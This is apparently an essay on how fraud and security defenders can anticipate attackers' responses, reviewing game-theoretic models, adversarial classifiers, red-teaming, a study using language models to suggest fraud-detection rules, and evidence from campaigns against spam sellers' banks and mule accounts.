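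Woods and Simpson extended the weakest-link model to several companies with the same insurer. The companies run similar systems, so an attack that is profitable against one is profitable against all. When one makes a claim, the insurer can tell the others what to block. In their simulations, sharing this information could increase every company's net revenue, especially when uncertainty was high or the companies had invested little.

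However, the benefit depended on the companies having different defences. If four shops all block the same seven attacks, the attacker uses the same eighth attack against each of them, and all four lose money while learning about only one attack. They can learn about several attacks at once if each shop leaves a different one unblocked. A group of shops that share fraud data may therefore learn less if they all buy the same detection system.

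A repair can also cover more than the attack that prompted it. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, consider an AI system whose defenders repeatedly find and fix weaknesses. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks in ten families of ten, and each round of testing reveals one at random. Fixing everything takes an average of 519 rounds if each repair covers only the attack just found, but 29 if it covers the whole family. This is another reason for the gift-card shop to write one rule that covers everything the buyer can resell as a code.

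These averages assume that the defender keeps every earlier repair and that the number of possible attacks stays fixed. A fraud team breaks the first assumption if it withdraws an old rule because the rule no longer catches anyone. If the number of possible attacks keeps growing, the defender can eventually block each one and still always have at least one gap open.

### Learning when the attacker responds

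Barth and colleagues measure how much the attacker earns, which can differ from what the shop loses, as in the earlier example of takeovers. A defender who wants to minimize its own losses can't judge a different rule just by testing it on last year's attacks, since fraudsters would have attacked differently under that rule.

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) studies this problem for learned detectors. It assumes that each attacker chooses a best response to the detector. It measures the defender's "regret", or shortfall from the best fixed strategy, with a definition in which the sequence of attacks depends on the detection probabilities.

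*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows the number of attackers, their aims and the number of targets each can hit to change in every round. The defender chooses how likely it is to protect each target, and the attackers respond by attacking the targets that benefit them most. The defender's total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, even if it sees only the combined result. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

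A 2015 method by Balcan and colleagues used similarly limited information on a simpler problem, with one attacker per round, and its regret bound grew with T^(2/3). Halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds under the new bound and eight times as many under the old one. But the defender in Chen and colleagues' model knows how much each type of attacker gains from each target, which a fraud team rarely knows.

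### Combining preparation with fast repair

Preparation can reduce how much a defender has to react later. *The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) adds software development to the weakest-link model. Before launch, the developer can pay for design reviews and tests, which make attacks more expensive and reduce the developer's uncertainty about which weaknesses remain. In the paper's example, this work raised the overall return on security spending and reduced the number of defences needed at launch.

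One reason to prepare for attacks is that early repairs cost less. Heitzenrater and colleagues cite estimates that fixing a software problem costs 100 to 1,000 times as much once the system is in use as when the developer is still deciding what to build. Their example assumes that developers fix every problem they find and that the fixes always work. A shop designing a new refund process might also save money by checking early how someone could abuse it, though the cost ratio for fraud could be very different.

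Majumdar and Chavan treat finding weaknesses early and repairing them quickly as separate investments. In their model, the defender and the attacker race to find a weakness. If the defender wins, nothing happens. If the attacker wins, the attacker profits until the defender repairs it. Let m be the rate at which the defender finds weaknesses before an attack and μ the rate at which it repairs them afterwards. The attacker gives up when

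m·μ ≥ v·r / c

where v is the attacker's gain per unit of time while the weakness is open, r is how quickly a unit of effort finds it, and c is the cost of that effort. Suppose the right-hand side is 4 and both of the defender's rates are 1. The attacker then wins half of the races. The defender can drive the attacker away by quadrupling either rate or by doubling both, so reacting faster can sometimes replace preparation completely.

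Spending enough to drive the attacker away isn't always worthwhile. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, where attacks are cheap, a defender who can improve only early discovery (m) raises it from 1 to 2.78. A defender who can also pay for faster repair (μ) raises m to only 1.21 and μ to 2.30. The attacker wins 58% of the races in both cases, but the average time a weakness stays open to the attacker is less than half as long in the second. A fraud team that counted only successful attacks would see no improvement, although its losses would be much lower.

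These figures are illustrations, not estimates from real attacks. But fraud teams can probably measure their repair speed more easily than their chance of finding an unknown attack first. They can record when a new kind of fraud began, when they noticed it and when they blocked it.

### Evidence from hospitals

All of these results come from mathematics or simulations. The closest thing to a real test, described by Johnson in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, is a study of security investments and data breaches at 2,386 American hospitals over five years. Investments that hospitals made in advance were more cost-effective and were associated with fewer security failures than investments they made after a breach. The full study, *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector* (2014), found that proactive investments had a larger effect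 when hospitals made them voluntarily than when they made them under external pressure.

Differences between the hospitals may explain part of this apparent evidence against reacting. Hospitals that invest voluntarily before a breach may be better managed in other ways. Those that invest after one have already shown themselves vulnerable, and might have had more failures however much they spent. The weaker effect of investment under pressure fits this explanation, although hospitals may also spend less carefully when they are told to invest.

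Hospitals also don't meet the conditions that make reacting work well. Waiting for a breach is expensive, because a single one can expose thousands of patients' records and force the hospital to notify them. And most hospitals probably have too few breaches to learn much from them, whereas a large online shop may see hundreds of fraud attempts in a day. The hospital results are therefore a better guide to rare and serious frauds, such as an employee selling access to customer accounts, than to stolen-card orders.

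## How can defenders find the next attack before it is used?

To prepare for the right attack, the team has to predict what fraudsters will do after a new rule. That requires the payoff, (1 − p)·v − c, of attacks that nobody has tried on the shop yet, where p is the block rate, v is the take and c is the cost. Loss records don't cover these attacks, so the team has to estimate all three values in other ways.

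### Ranking the alternatives before a rule goes live

The simplest method is to list in a spreadsheet every route the team can think of from a fraudster's first step to cash. At the gift-card shop, a fraudster might start with a stolen card, a hijacked account or an invented identity, or might pose as an honest customer who wants a refund. The fraudster might then take gift cards, game credits, phones or the refund itself, and would have to sell most of these to get cash.

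Some first steps in a fraud make several attacks possible. Kurshan and Shen describe how criminals who take over a bank account typically change its login and contact details to lock the owner out, then drain it through one or more payment channels. A rule that blocks one channel leaves the others open to the same criminal, who already has everything needed to use them.

The team then estimates how much money an attacker will make from each route after the new rule takes effect. In the earlier example with three attacks, the team would have seen that the card rule alone would increase losses by pushing the attacker into takeovers. It could have waited until the takeover rule was ready and launched both together.

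These estimates will be rough, but even large errors may not change the ranking. In the example, takeovers cost the attacker $60 per attempt but would still rank above refund fraud at any cost below $100, so the team doesn't need the exact figure. Leaving out a route is a more serious problem than getting a cost wrong, so the list should include small variations on the blocked attack, such as $190 gift cards or the same order placed by phone.

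Defenders should record how long each fraud stays hidden. Kurshan and Shen cite figures suggesting that nearly 58% of identity thefts are discovered only after four months, and about 25% only after two years. An attack that brings in little per purchase may still be the most profitable if the fraudster can use the same identity for months. Invented identities can last even longer, because there is often no victim to complain.

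### Watching for early signs

Someone who buys a batch of stolen card numbers doesn't know which ones still work. To find out, the buyer may make tiny purchases or try one card after another until a payment goes through. The failed attempts show up in the shop's records the same day, perhaps weeks before the first cardholder disputes a charge. If failed payments jump on a product that has never had much fraud, the shop's fraud team has some time to act.

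A failed payment is weak evidence of fraud by itself, since honest customers mistype numbers and use expired cards. In *Patching the Blind Spots*, a study by eBay researchers (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a rule that picked out repeated failed payments to one address had a "lift" of 1.09, meaning the fraud rate among those transactions was only 1.09 times the overall rate. When the rule also required the buyer to be in the top fifth on a measure of customer type, the lift rose to 71.6. If 1% of all transactions were fraudulent, about 72% of those meeting both conditions would be.

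Fraudsters also test a shop's limits. Butler and colleagues observe that they "poke" around a system looking for holes, and that fraud then gathers close to the line between orders that pass and orders sent to an investigator. A team can look for this by counting orders just below each limit, much as researchers did at the Danish bank. But a cluster there shows that fraudsters have already found the limit, so this warning sign appears later than a rise in failed payments.

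Prices on criminal forums may be more useful than conversation because they let the team estimate c. If stolen logins for the shop became $25 cheaper in the three-attack example, takeovers would pay $145, which is more than stolen cards paid before any rule. Attackers would then start to switch even if the shop changed nothing. However, sellers on forums exaggerate, and by the time a method appears in a public tutorial, its inventors may have been using it for months.

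### Having a team attack the system

The block rate p is the hardest number to estimate for an attack that nobody is using. The shop can measure it by having a "red team" of authorized staff or contractors try the attack. They might attempt to take over test accounts, buy gift cards with them and resell the codes, recording how long each step takes and what it costs.

A few red-team attempts can be informative. In the three-attack example, takeovers pay better than the attacker's outside option only if more than about 37% of attempts succeed. If the success rate were 37%, seven failures in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. A red team that fails seven times has fairly good evidence that takeovers aren't worthwhile for an attacker of the same ability, but much weaker evidence about a specialist who hijacks accounts every day.

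The team should continue each attack until it has obtained cash, rather than stopping once it has access to an account. It should also try channels that the detection system doesn't cover, such as phoning to change an order after the shop has approved it. A program that searches for better ways to fill in the order form would never find this trick.

Within the order form, though, programs are better than people at finding attacks. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, used data from an experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. They were much less successful than an automated attack. Li and colleagues conclude that tests with automated attacks probably overstate the danger in many settings, although professional spammers may be better at evading filters than the people in the experiment.

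### Computing the attacker's reply

An automated attack can also help build the detector. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) trained a spam filter on how spammers would respond to it, instead of on what spammers had done before.

The study began with an ordinary filter that adds up the evidence from each word in an email and marks the email as spam if the total is above a threshold. For each spam email the filter caught, the study calculated the cheapest set of changes that would bring the total below the threshold. The spammer makes those changes if they cost less than getting the email through is worth. In the experiments, adding a word cost 1 and getting an email through was worth 20, so a spammer would add at most about 20 words.

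The new filter then considers where each email could have come from. If A(x) is the spammer's best alteration of an email x, the probability of seeing a particular email x′ among the altered spam is

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

Suppose a shop's records contain 300 orders for a gift card alone, of which 100 were fraudulent, and 100 orders for a gift card with a cheap phone case, of which two were fraudulent. An ordinary detector blocks the first kind and passes the second, so fraudsters can respond by adding a phone case. If they all do so, 102 of the 200 orders with a phone case will be fraudulent. A detector built to account for this switch blocks those orders from the start.

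Dalvi and colleagues tested their filter on a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones. The table shows how many spam emails each filter missed when wrongly blocking a legitimate email was counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam one.

| What the spammer does | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
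| Adds words, paying by the letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter missed every spam email once spammers could add words, while the new one did about as well as if they had changed nothing. Neither filter wrongly blocked more than two legitimate emails.

These results assume that each side knows all of the other's costs, and that the spammer has the perfect knowledge of the filter that Lowd and Meek considered unrealistic. They also assume the spammer believes the filter is ordinary. In the gift-card example, the new detector is designed for fraudsters who all add a phone case, so it isn't set up to block gift cards bought on their own. A fraudster who realizes this can leave out the phone case.

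When Dalvi and colleagues let spammers and a spam filter keep responding to each other, the filter's performance alternated between two levels and never settled. Spammers added innocent-looking words until the filter learned to associate those words with spam, then switched to others. The next filter was trained on little spam containing the old words, so it treated them as innocent again. A fraud team can fall into the same cycle if it keeps only the rules that have caught someone recently.

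### Retraining until no evasion works

Li and colleagues avoid some of this forgetting by keeping every simulated evasion in the training data. Their method works as follows.

1. Train a detector on past examples.
2. For each known malicious example, search for the altered version that best combines a low suspicion score with a low cost of alteration.
3. Add any new versions to the training data, labelled as malicious.
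4. Train the detector again, and repeat until the search produces nothing new.

In the search, the attacker minimizes

f(x) + c(x, x₀)

where f is the detector's score for the altered version x, and c is the cost of getting there from the original x₀. If even the best version is still caught, the attacker keeps the original.

The process usually took five to 20 rounds. When it stops, the detector's total error on its enlarged training data is an upper limit on its error against the simulated attacker, because the data include that attacker's best alteration of every known example. This guarantee does not hold if a real attacker can find a better alteration than the search did.

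The method worked with 2,000 word features, while an earlier one by Li and Vorobeychik could handle only 10 to 30. In a test with images of handwritten digits, the retrained detectors did about as well as ordinary ones on unaltered images.

Retraining needs an estimate of attackers' costs, but it can work even if that estimate is wrong. Li and colleagues tested a detector designed for attackers whose costs rise exponentially with the size of a change against attackers whose costs rose with its square, and the detector still performed well. A wrong assumption about which changes attackers can make is more dangerous. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, using PDF files that carry malicious software. They retrained four detectors on attacks that altered only the numbers describing a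 file. They then tested the detectors against a program that altered the files themselves and checked that the altered files still did harm.

Retraining protected the two detectors that examined a file's content, but it didn't adequately protect the two that examined its structure. The simulated attacks included changes that would have broken the malicious software. When the researchers identified the features an attacker couldn't change without breaking the attack, and held them fixed during retraining, the structural detectors became robust too. At the gift-card shop, a fraudster can change the amount, time and name on an order, but still needs the code sent somewhere they can read it.

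In the same study, detectors retrained on one real attack program resisted that program but were fragile against others. Detectors retrained on the more abstract attacks, with the essential features held fixed, resisted all the programs fairly well. Defenders who train a detector only on their own red team's preferred attack may therefore gain less protection than they expect.

Even with perfect cost estimates, retraining finds only new versions of old frauds, because every search starts from a known example. It can reveal that a fraudster would switch from gift cards to game credits, if the model allows that change, but not that the fraudster would stop buying things and start claiming refunds.

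### The double oracle method

A defender who wants to cover different kinds of attack can treat the problem as a game in which each side chooses from a list of options. The full lists may be enormous, but most options are probably bad. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the double oracle method, which starts with a few options and adds others only when one side would benefit from them. An "oracle" here is any procedure that finds one side's best response to what the other is doing.

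Suppose the shop has one team of investigators, which can watch for one kind of fraud each day. The attacker knows how often the team watches for each kind, but not which kind it is watching for today. The attacker gains whatever the shop loses. The invented figures below are the shop's expected loss per attempt.

| Investigators watch | Stolen cards | Takeovers | Refund fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
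| Card orders | $0 | $120 | $50 |
| Account logins | $100 | $20 | $50 |
| Refund claims | $100 | $120 | $0 |

The method begins with one option on each list, say watching card orders for the shop and stolen cards for the attacker.

1. The attacker gains nothing from stolen cards while the investigators watch card orders. The best response is takeovers, which bring in $120, so takeovers join the attacker's list. The shop has no better response to stolen cards than the one it has.
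2. With the shop still limited to card orders, the attacker always chooses takeovers. The shop's best response is to watch logins, which cuts the loss to $20, so that option joins its list.
3. Each side now has two options. The shop does best by watching card orders on 40% of days and logins on 60%, since both attacks then bring in $60 on average. The attacker divides attempts equally between them.
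4. Each side looks for something better. Refund fraud would bring in only $50, and watching refund claims would raise the shop's loss to $110. Neither side has anything to add, so the method stops.

The solution requires investigators to choose at random between watching logins and watching card payments. If they always watched logins, the attacker would use stolen cards and take $100 each time. Refund claims go unwatched because refund fraud is less profitable than the other attacks, even when the team partly suppresses those.

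McMahan and colleagues proved that the method always reaches the solution of the full game if both lists are finite and one side's gains equal the other's losses. They used it to plan a robot's path through a building where an opponent had hidden sensors. With 92 possible sensor placements on a detailed map, the method took about 18 seconds and 30 rounds. A standard method took almost two and a half hours, partly because the computer ran short of memory.

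Defenders can also stop the method early and still know the margin of error. After the second round above, for instance, the best responses show that the shop's loss in the full game is between $20 and $120. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025), which applies the method to conservation patrols, limits the number of rounds to save time.

The margin of error covers only attacks that the model includes. Suppose fraudsters could also steal loyalty points, which would cost the shop $90 per attempt whatever the investigators were watching. The method would still report a loss of $60, because the model leaves out this attack. Real attackers would steal loyalty points every time, and the shop would lose $90 per attempt. If the team had included both the attack and the option of watching loyalty accounts to stop it completely, the solution would have reduced the loss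 to about $71.

### What the method needs from a fraud team

In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) used the double oracle method to decide which fraud alerts to investigate. They grouped the frauds in a public set of European card payments into six types. They dropped the types that set off alerts no honest payment triggered, since investigators should always check those alerts. This left three types, with average losses of €94, €121 and €160.

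Honest payments also triggered about 96 alerts every half hour, and the investigators could check only a fraction of them. Because there were too many possible policies to list, each side used reinforcement learning to find a good response to the other. The method settled in fewer than 15 rounds. It typically reduced losses by at least 25% compared with the alternatives when the attacker knew the policy and responded as well as possible.

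The model needed a cost for each attack and a total budget for the attacker. The researchers set the costs at 1, 3 and 2 units, without evidence from real fraudsters. Errors in the budget raised losses by less than 10%, and guessing too low was slightly safer than guessing too high. The researchers didn't report a similar test for the costs, which determine which attack a fraudster tries next.

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* offers a way to handle unknown payoffs. The defender describes several types of attacker, gives each a probability and chooses the detector that does best on average. This helps a team that is unsure whether takeovers cost fraudsters $60 or $160, but it can't account for takeovers if the team has never thought of them.

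Even careful work can overlook attacks that detectors miss. Tong, Laszka and colleagues also tested their method on network intrusions. They removed one of the eight kinds of attack because it never set off an alert, so no policy for investigating alerts could catch it. Removing it was reasonable for comparing policies, but an attacker who knew the system would choose that attack.

### Language models that look for blind spots

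Qu and colleagues asked language models to suggest patterns that a fraud detector might be missing. The detector was made up of thousands of decision trees, and the researchers couldn't change it. They gave each language model a summary of the trees and a list showing which features raised the scores of fraudulent payments and which contributed little. They told the model to act as a red-team analyst, think like a fraudster who knows which features the detector relies on, and write 50 rules, each based mainly on a feature that the detector underused.

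Three language models did this ten times each. A program discarded any rule that didn't work or duplicated another. It also required each remaining rule to match at least three past transactions in the relevant score range, and those transactions had to have a higher fraud rate than average.

The rules then adjust the detector's score without changing the detector. If r is the share of past transactions that an order outscores, the adjusted value r* satisfies

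log(r* / (1 − r*)) = log(r / (1 − r)) + Σ log(liftₖ)

where the sum covers every rule k that the order meets. An order that outscores 90% of others has odds of 9 to 1 on this scale. Meeting a rule with a lift of 2 doubles the odds to 18 to 1, which moves the order to about the 95% mark. The system averages the results of all the runs, and the team can switch the rules off at any time.

The researchers tested this on payments from January to early March 2026. They measured recall, the share of fraud the system catches, and precision, the share of its alerts that are really fraud. At equal precision, the rules raised recall by an average of 2.26 percentage points, so the system caught about 23 more of every 1,000 frauds. At equal recall, they raised precision by 1.60 percentage points.

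Training the detector further on newer data instead made it worse. Even one cautious extra round lowered recall by 7.69 points at equal precision. The training data included only payments that earlier filters had approved, so it lacked labels for the payments those filters had blocked. The test data came from a small group of customers whose payments the company approves regardless of score. Qu and colleagues didn't try training methods that correct for this bias, so the result doesn't show that all retraining would fail.

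The effect on recall depended heavily on the choice of language model. The best model raised recall by 3.88 points by itself, while another lowered it by 0.28. On a public set of bank-account data, the model that had done worst did best. Combining all three models avoided the worst results, but on the public data it changed recall by only −0.13 to +0.27 points.

The researchers also replayed seven months of payments through one of the company's older production detectors. They fixed the rules and all their weights using data from February 2026, then tested them from March to September. Precision at equal recall was higher in every month, by 5.64 points overall, but the results for May and June were uncertain enough that there may have been no real improvement in those months. At looser cut-offs, where the detector raises more alerts, the rules made it slightly worse.

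The rules performed well for seven months without an update. The study shows that they improved coverage of existing fraud that the detector had been scoring too low, but not that language models can predict new attacks. A rule had to match past fraud to survive the screening, so the program would have discarded any rule against a completely new attack.

The company had also not deployed the rules, so fraudsters in the replay had no reason to avoid them. That the rules lasted seven months is therefore weak evidence of how long they would last in use. Qu and colleagues didn't compare the language models with ordinary rule mining, in which a program searches past data for combinations of features that pick out fraud. They call this the study's main gap. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the models' reasoning about fraudsters contributed beyond a search of the detector's neglected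 features.

To test directly whether its rules anticipate new attacks, a team could take a kind of fraud that first appeared in, say, June and check whether the rules from February would have caught it. The team could also keep the rules that match no past fraud and run them without blocking payments. If one of them began to match payments, investigators could look at those payments before any losses came in.

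### Reweighting fraud indicators at Amazon

FraudFox, the production system at Amazon that Butler and colleagues describe, combines scores from several separate fraud indicators and changes how much weight each one gets as it learns which orders were fraudulent. After each labelled order, the new weights are

w_new = w_old + a·K·(z − y)

where z is 1 for a fraudulent order and 0 for an honest one, y is the probability of fraud that the system had predicted, and K determines how far each weight moves in response to the error. The factor a depends on how recent the order is, so that the system can gradually forget old patterns.

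The system also learns more from orders near the line between passing and investigating. An order at distance D from the line gets an importance of

β·e^(−α·D)

With β at 1 and α at 0.5, an order on the line gets full weight, one 2 units away gets 37% and one 6 units away gets 5%. This weighting is a modest form of anticipation. Butler and colleagues expect fraudsters to adjust their orders until they just pass, so the researchers concentrate the system's learning near the line.

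The evidence for FraudFox is thinner than one might expect for a system in use. A graph shows losses at Amazon falling visibly after the system was introduced, but gives no amounts. The test of adaptation used artificial data with two indicators, one nearly perfect and one nearly useless, which suddenly swapped roles. Errors jumped at the swap whether or not the system could adapt. A version with fixed weights did not recover, but FraudFox did, and it recovered faster when it forgot old data.

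The test shows a fast reaction to a change that has already happened. In practice, the reaction would also have to wait for labels. *SR-Fraud* (2026) also depends on outcomes. In that system, one language model rates doubtful payments on a five-level scale, and another keeps a store of corrections that past results have confirmed.

FraudFox can give weight only to indicators that already exist. If one of them detects account takeovers, the system can rely on it more when takeovers increase. But if fraudsters move to refund claims and no indicator covers refunds, changing the weights won't help until someone builds one.

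## Which defences leave the attacker without a good alternative?

A team that knows roughly what each attack pays can judge a defence by how much it lowers the most the attacker can still earn. In the earlier example, stolen cards paid $140 per attempt, account takeovers $120 and refund fraud $80, and the attacker could earn $50 by leaving the shop alone. The card rule cost the attacker only $20 per attempt, because account takeovers still paid $120. To reduce the attacker's earnings further, the team has to lower the payoffs of all the attacks that pay well at the same time, or block something they all depend on.

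### Spreading detection across attacks

Suppose the team can raise its block rates by a total of 50 percentage points. If it applies all 50 to stolen cards, the attacker switches to takeovers and still earns $120. If it divides them as follows, no attack pays more than $76.

| Attack | Payoff before | Points added | New block rate | New payoff | Shop's loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
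| Stolen cards | $140 | 32 | 52% | $76 | $96 |
| Takeovers | $120 | 14.7 | 54.7% | $76 | $136 |
| Refund fraud | $80 | 3.3 | 13.3% | $76 | $104 |

The team can find this split by starting with the most profitable attack and working down.

1. Add 10 points to stolen cards, which then pay $120, the same as takeovers.
2. Add another 20 points to stolen cards and 13.3 to takeovers, so that both pay $80, the same as refund fraud.
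3. Divide the remaining 6.7 points among all three so that their payoffs stay equal as they fall.

In *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) turned this procedure into an algorithm called ORIGAMI. It was designed for problems such as assigning air marshals to flights, where the attacker can learn how often the defender covers each target but not which ones are covered today. With 100 targets and 10 guards, there are about 17 trillion possible assignments. ORIGAMI avoids listing them by working only with the probability that each target is covered. The resulting coverage probabilities are the best the defender can choose, provided that covering an attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

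Detection is therefore wasted on any attack that already pays less than the attacker's best option. If the shop has fewer than 43 points to allocate, it should put none into detecting refund fraud.

The attacker in the table has no reason to prefer one attack to another, but the shop loses $40 more from a takeover than from a stolen-card purchase. Kiekintveld and colleagues assume that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, and a defender can often make this happen. If the shop adds 31.5 points to stolen cards instead of 32, stolen cards pay the attacker $77 and become the best choice, and the shop loses $97 per attempt.

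To make all three attacks worth no more to the attacker than the outside option of $50, the team needs to add 45 points to stolen cards, 23.3 to takeovers and 25 to refund fraud, or about 93 in total. The team's original three rules, written one after another, added 120 because each was stricter than necessary. Using the lower total depends on good estimates of what the attacker earns, and a team with poor estimates would want to keep some of the extra strictness as a safety margin.

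These totals assume that a point of detection costs the same for every attack. If a point cost three times as much for takeovers, it would still be best to equalize the payoffs of the most profitable attacks. But the original budget would lower the attacker's best payoff only to about $93, with nothing spent on refund fraud. Each additional point also tends to cost more as the block rate rises, because the remaining fraud looks more like honest business.

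### Finding a step that the attacks share

A choke point is a step that many different attacks must pass through. A thief who buys gift cards or phones with stolen card numbers usually has to resell them, and so does one who orders them from a hijacked account. If a control at this stage removes a share r of what successful attacks bring in, an attempt pays

(1 − p)·(1 − r)·v − c

With r at 57% and the shop's original block rates, stolen cards pay about $49, takeovers $17 and refund fraud $18. Every attack now pays less than the outside option, so the attacker leaves even though the shop has written no new rules. The shop also didn't have to predict the next attack, because the control would reduce the profit from any attack whose proceeds pass through the same step, including one nobody had thought of.

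This last condition is easy to overlook. An attacker who claims a false refund may receive the money directly in a bank account and have nothing to resell. If the control misses refund fraud, the attacker can still make $80 from it and switches to it, so the shop would also need a refund rule.

Barth and colleagues show how to choose a choke point in their model, where an attack is a path of steps through a graph. If the attacker's whole reward lies at one place, the defender should look for a "cut", meaning a set of steps that every path to the reward must cross. The best choice is the minimum cut, which has the smallest total attack surface and is therefore the cheapest to defend. The defender spends the whole budget B on the cut, giving each step

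B·w/Z

where w is the attack surface of that step and Z is the total for the cut. This adds at least B/Z to the cost of every path.

Suppose stolen cards, account takeovers and refund fraud have attack surfaces of 4, 3 and 3, and all three lead to a resale step with an attack surface of 2. Spending $100 across the three entry points adds $10 to the cost of each attack, while spending it on the resale step adds $50.

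The minimum cut can fail if the attacker earns something before reaching the end of the path. In one of Barth and colleagues' examples, a company has a valuable database behind a less valuable web server. If the company defends only the database, the attacker can break into the web server without spending anything, so the best defence divides the budget equally between them. Similarly, a fraudster who hijacks a customer's account can sell the password without placing an order. But the buyer still has to turn the account into cash, so a control at that stage should also lower the price of stolen passwords.

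### What happened when banks cut off spam sellers

Some of the best evidence on choke points comes from online shops that advertised counterfeit drugs, watches and software through spam. These shops depended on a chain of services similar to the one payment fraudsters use, although they weren't committing payment fraud and most of them shipped something. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010, then placed more than 100 orders to find out who supplied the goods and who handled the money.

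A good choke point has to be hard to replace as well as widely used. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods that the spam advertised, and a single registrar had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a new domain could cost less than $1, and a seller who lost one could go to any of about 900 registrars. Replacing a merchant account, which a shop needs to take card payments, took days or weeks.

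Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months afterwards. Many sellers changed banks, but they mostly rotated among those already in the study, and only one new bank appeared. The researchers suggested that American card issuers could refuse certain payments to these banks. A few test purchases would keep the list current, and issuers could update it faster than the sellers could open new accounts.

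Companies whose brands the sellers were copying soon tried something similar. They made test purchases to identify the sellers' merchant accounts, then complained to Visa or Mastercard, which put pressure on the sellers' banks. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 groups of sellers over two years. When an account stopped taking payments, they checked what happened to their next purchase from the same seller.

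| Next purchase | Accounts without a complaint | Accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |
| Number of accounts | 185 | 48 |

Complaints usually closed an account within 30 days, but their main effect was to move sellers to another bank. Sellers who had received a complaint were hardly more likely to stop taking payments than those who had not. Drug sellers were less likely to stop if they had received a complaint (13% compared with 18%).

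In counterfeit software, by contrast, six of the 16 sellers' accounts (38%) had no successful replacement after complaints. The sample is small, but other evidence also suggests that the trade collapsed. One group told its advertisers in November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a participant on a Russian-speaking forum soon reported that all the programs selling software had closed.

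McCoy and colleagues attribute this to persistence. A large software company pursued every group of sellers and every new account they opened, so a bank that accepted one could expect trouble almost immediately. The campaign against drug sellers was less thorough, and the drug sellers' business was larger and more profitable.

A seller who found another bank could still lose money held by the old one. Banks often kept back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover disputed payments. A seller with sales of $1 million a month and a 180-day holding period would have about $600,000 at risk whenever a bank closed the account. The counts in the table don't include these losses, so they understate what the complaints achieved.

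### How sellers got round the banks

To keep their accounts, some of the sellers tried to screen out test purchases by phoning new customers or asking for a photo of their driving licence, a card statement or a prescription. This also drove away real customers, and one advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were completed. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* reports that payment processors serving counterfeiters screened out test purchases with ordinary anti-fraud software and shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

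Two software groups stopped selling the products of the company that complained but kept counterfeiting other brands. The company could no longer accuse them of infringement, and the groups' banks let them continue. Drug sellers replaced brand-name pills with generics for the same reason.

Other sellers disguised their payments. In 2010, close to 90% of the drug purchases in the study carried the correct code for pharmacies. After Visa tightened its rules, the share with a false code, such as one for cosmetics or groceries, rose to nearly 70% by the last two months of the study. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. These arrangements were fragile because many banks closed such accounts as soon as they found out, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

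Sellers who lost card payments altogether tried Western Union, PayPal and Bitcoin. McCoy and colleagues report that software sellers had no success with PayPal or Bitcoin. Most customers expected to pay by card and could easily find another shop that accepted cards.

### Mule accounts and cryptocurrency

Scammers who rely on bank transfers need mule accounts, which receive the stolen money and pass it on. The account holder may be an accomplice, someone who answered a misleading job advert, or an invented person. As Herley's point about intermediaries implies, a mule account may last for only one or two uses, so the supply of accounts can limit how much criminals steal.

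Suppose a mule account costs a gang $400 and handles two transfers before the bank closes it, so each transfer costs $200. If the bank closes the account after one transfer, the cost per transfer doubles. If the bank freezes the stolen money before the gang can withdraw it, the gang loses that money too. Britain's refund rule gives the receiving bank a reason to freeze it.

Mule accounts may not be as scarce as the banks that served spam sellers. Few banks wanted risky merchants, but almost anyone with a bank account can become a mule. A bank would therefore learn more from the price of a mule account and the time a gang needs to replace one than from counting the accounts it closes.

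Ni and colleagues point out that freezing an account also removes it and its connections from the data that banks use to detect laundering. A bank that watches a suspicious account for another week might discover where the money goes next, but victims could lose more in the meantime. In Ni and colleagues' model, the best choice depends on how much the bank can still learn from the account.

Scammers can use cryptocurrency to avoid mule accounts. Bitcoin did not work for the software sellers in 2012, but scammers have more influence over how their victims pay. They can talk someone through opening an account at a cryptocurrency exchange and sending coins to a wallet that no bank can freeze. The British refund rule doesn't cover payments to exchanges.

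Taking payment in cryptocurrency mostly moves the choke point to the exchanges, because the victim still has to buy the coins and most criminals eventually want ordinary money. Exchanges can check customers at both stages, and the victim's bank can question the first payment to an exchange. But exchanges operate in many countries, and a criminal who wants to cash out needs only one exchange with weak checks.

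### Keeping the rule secret

A shop can also make an attack less attractive by making its outcome harder to predict. The simplest way is to keep the rules secret, so that fraudsters waste stolen cards on orders above the limit.

The Danish bank's thresholds show that a limit can stay secret. But fraudsters can work out some limits by testing them, so a shop should not depend on secrecy. If publishing the gift-card limit would make the whole defence useless, the shop needs another defence behind it.

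Keeping detection rules secret makes it harder for honest customers to fix a blocked order. Someone whose order fails without explanation can't correct a mistyped address or prove that the card is theirs. They may try several more times, which makes them look more suspicious. A shop can reduce this problem by offering customers a separate way to prove their identity, without saying which rule blocked the order.

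### Checking at random

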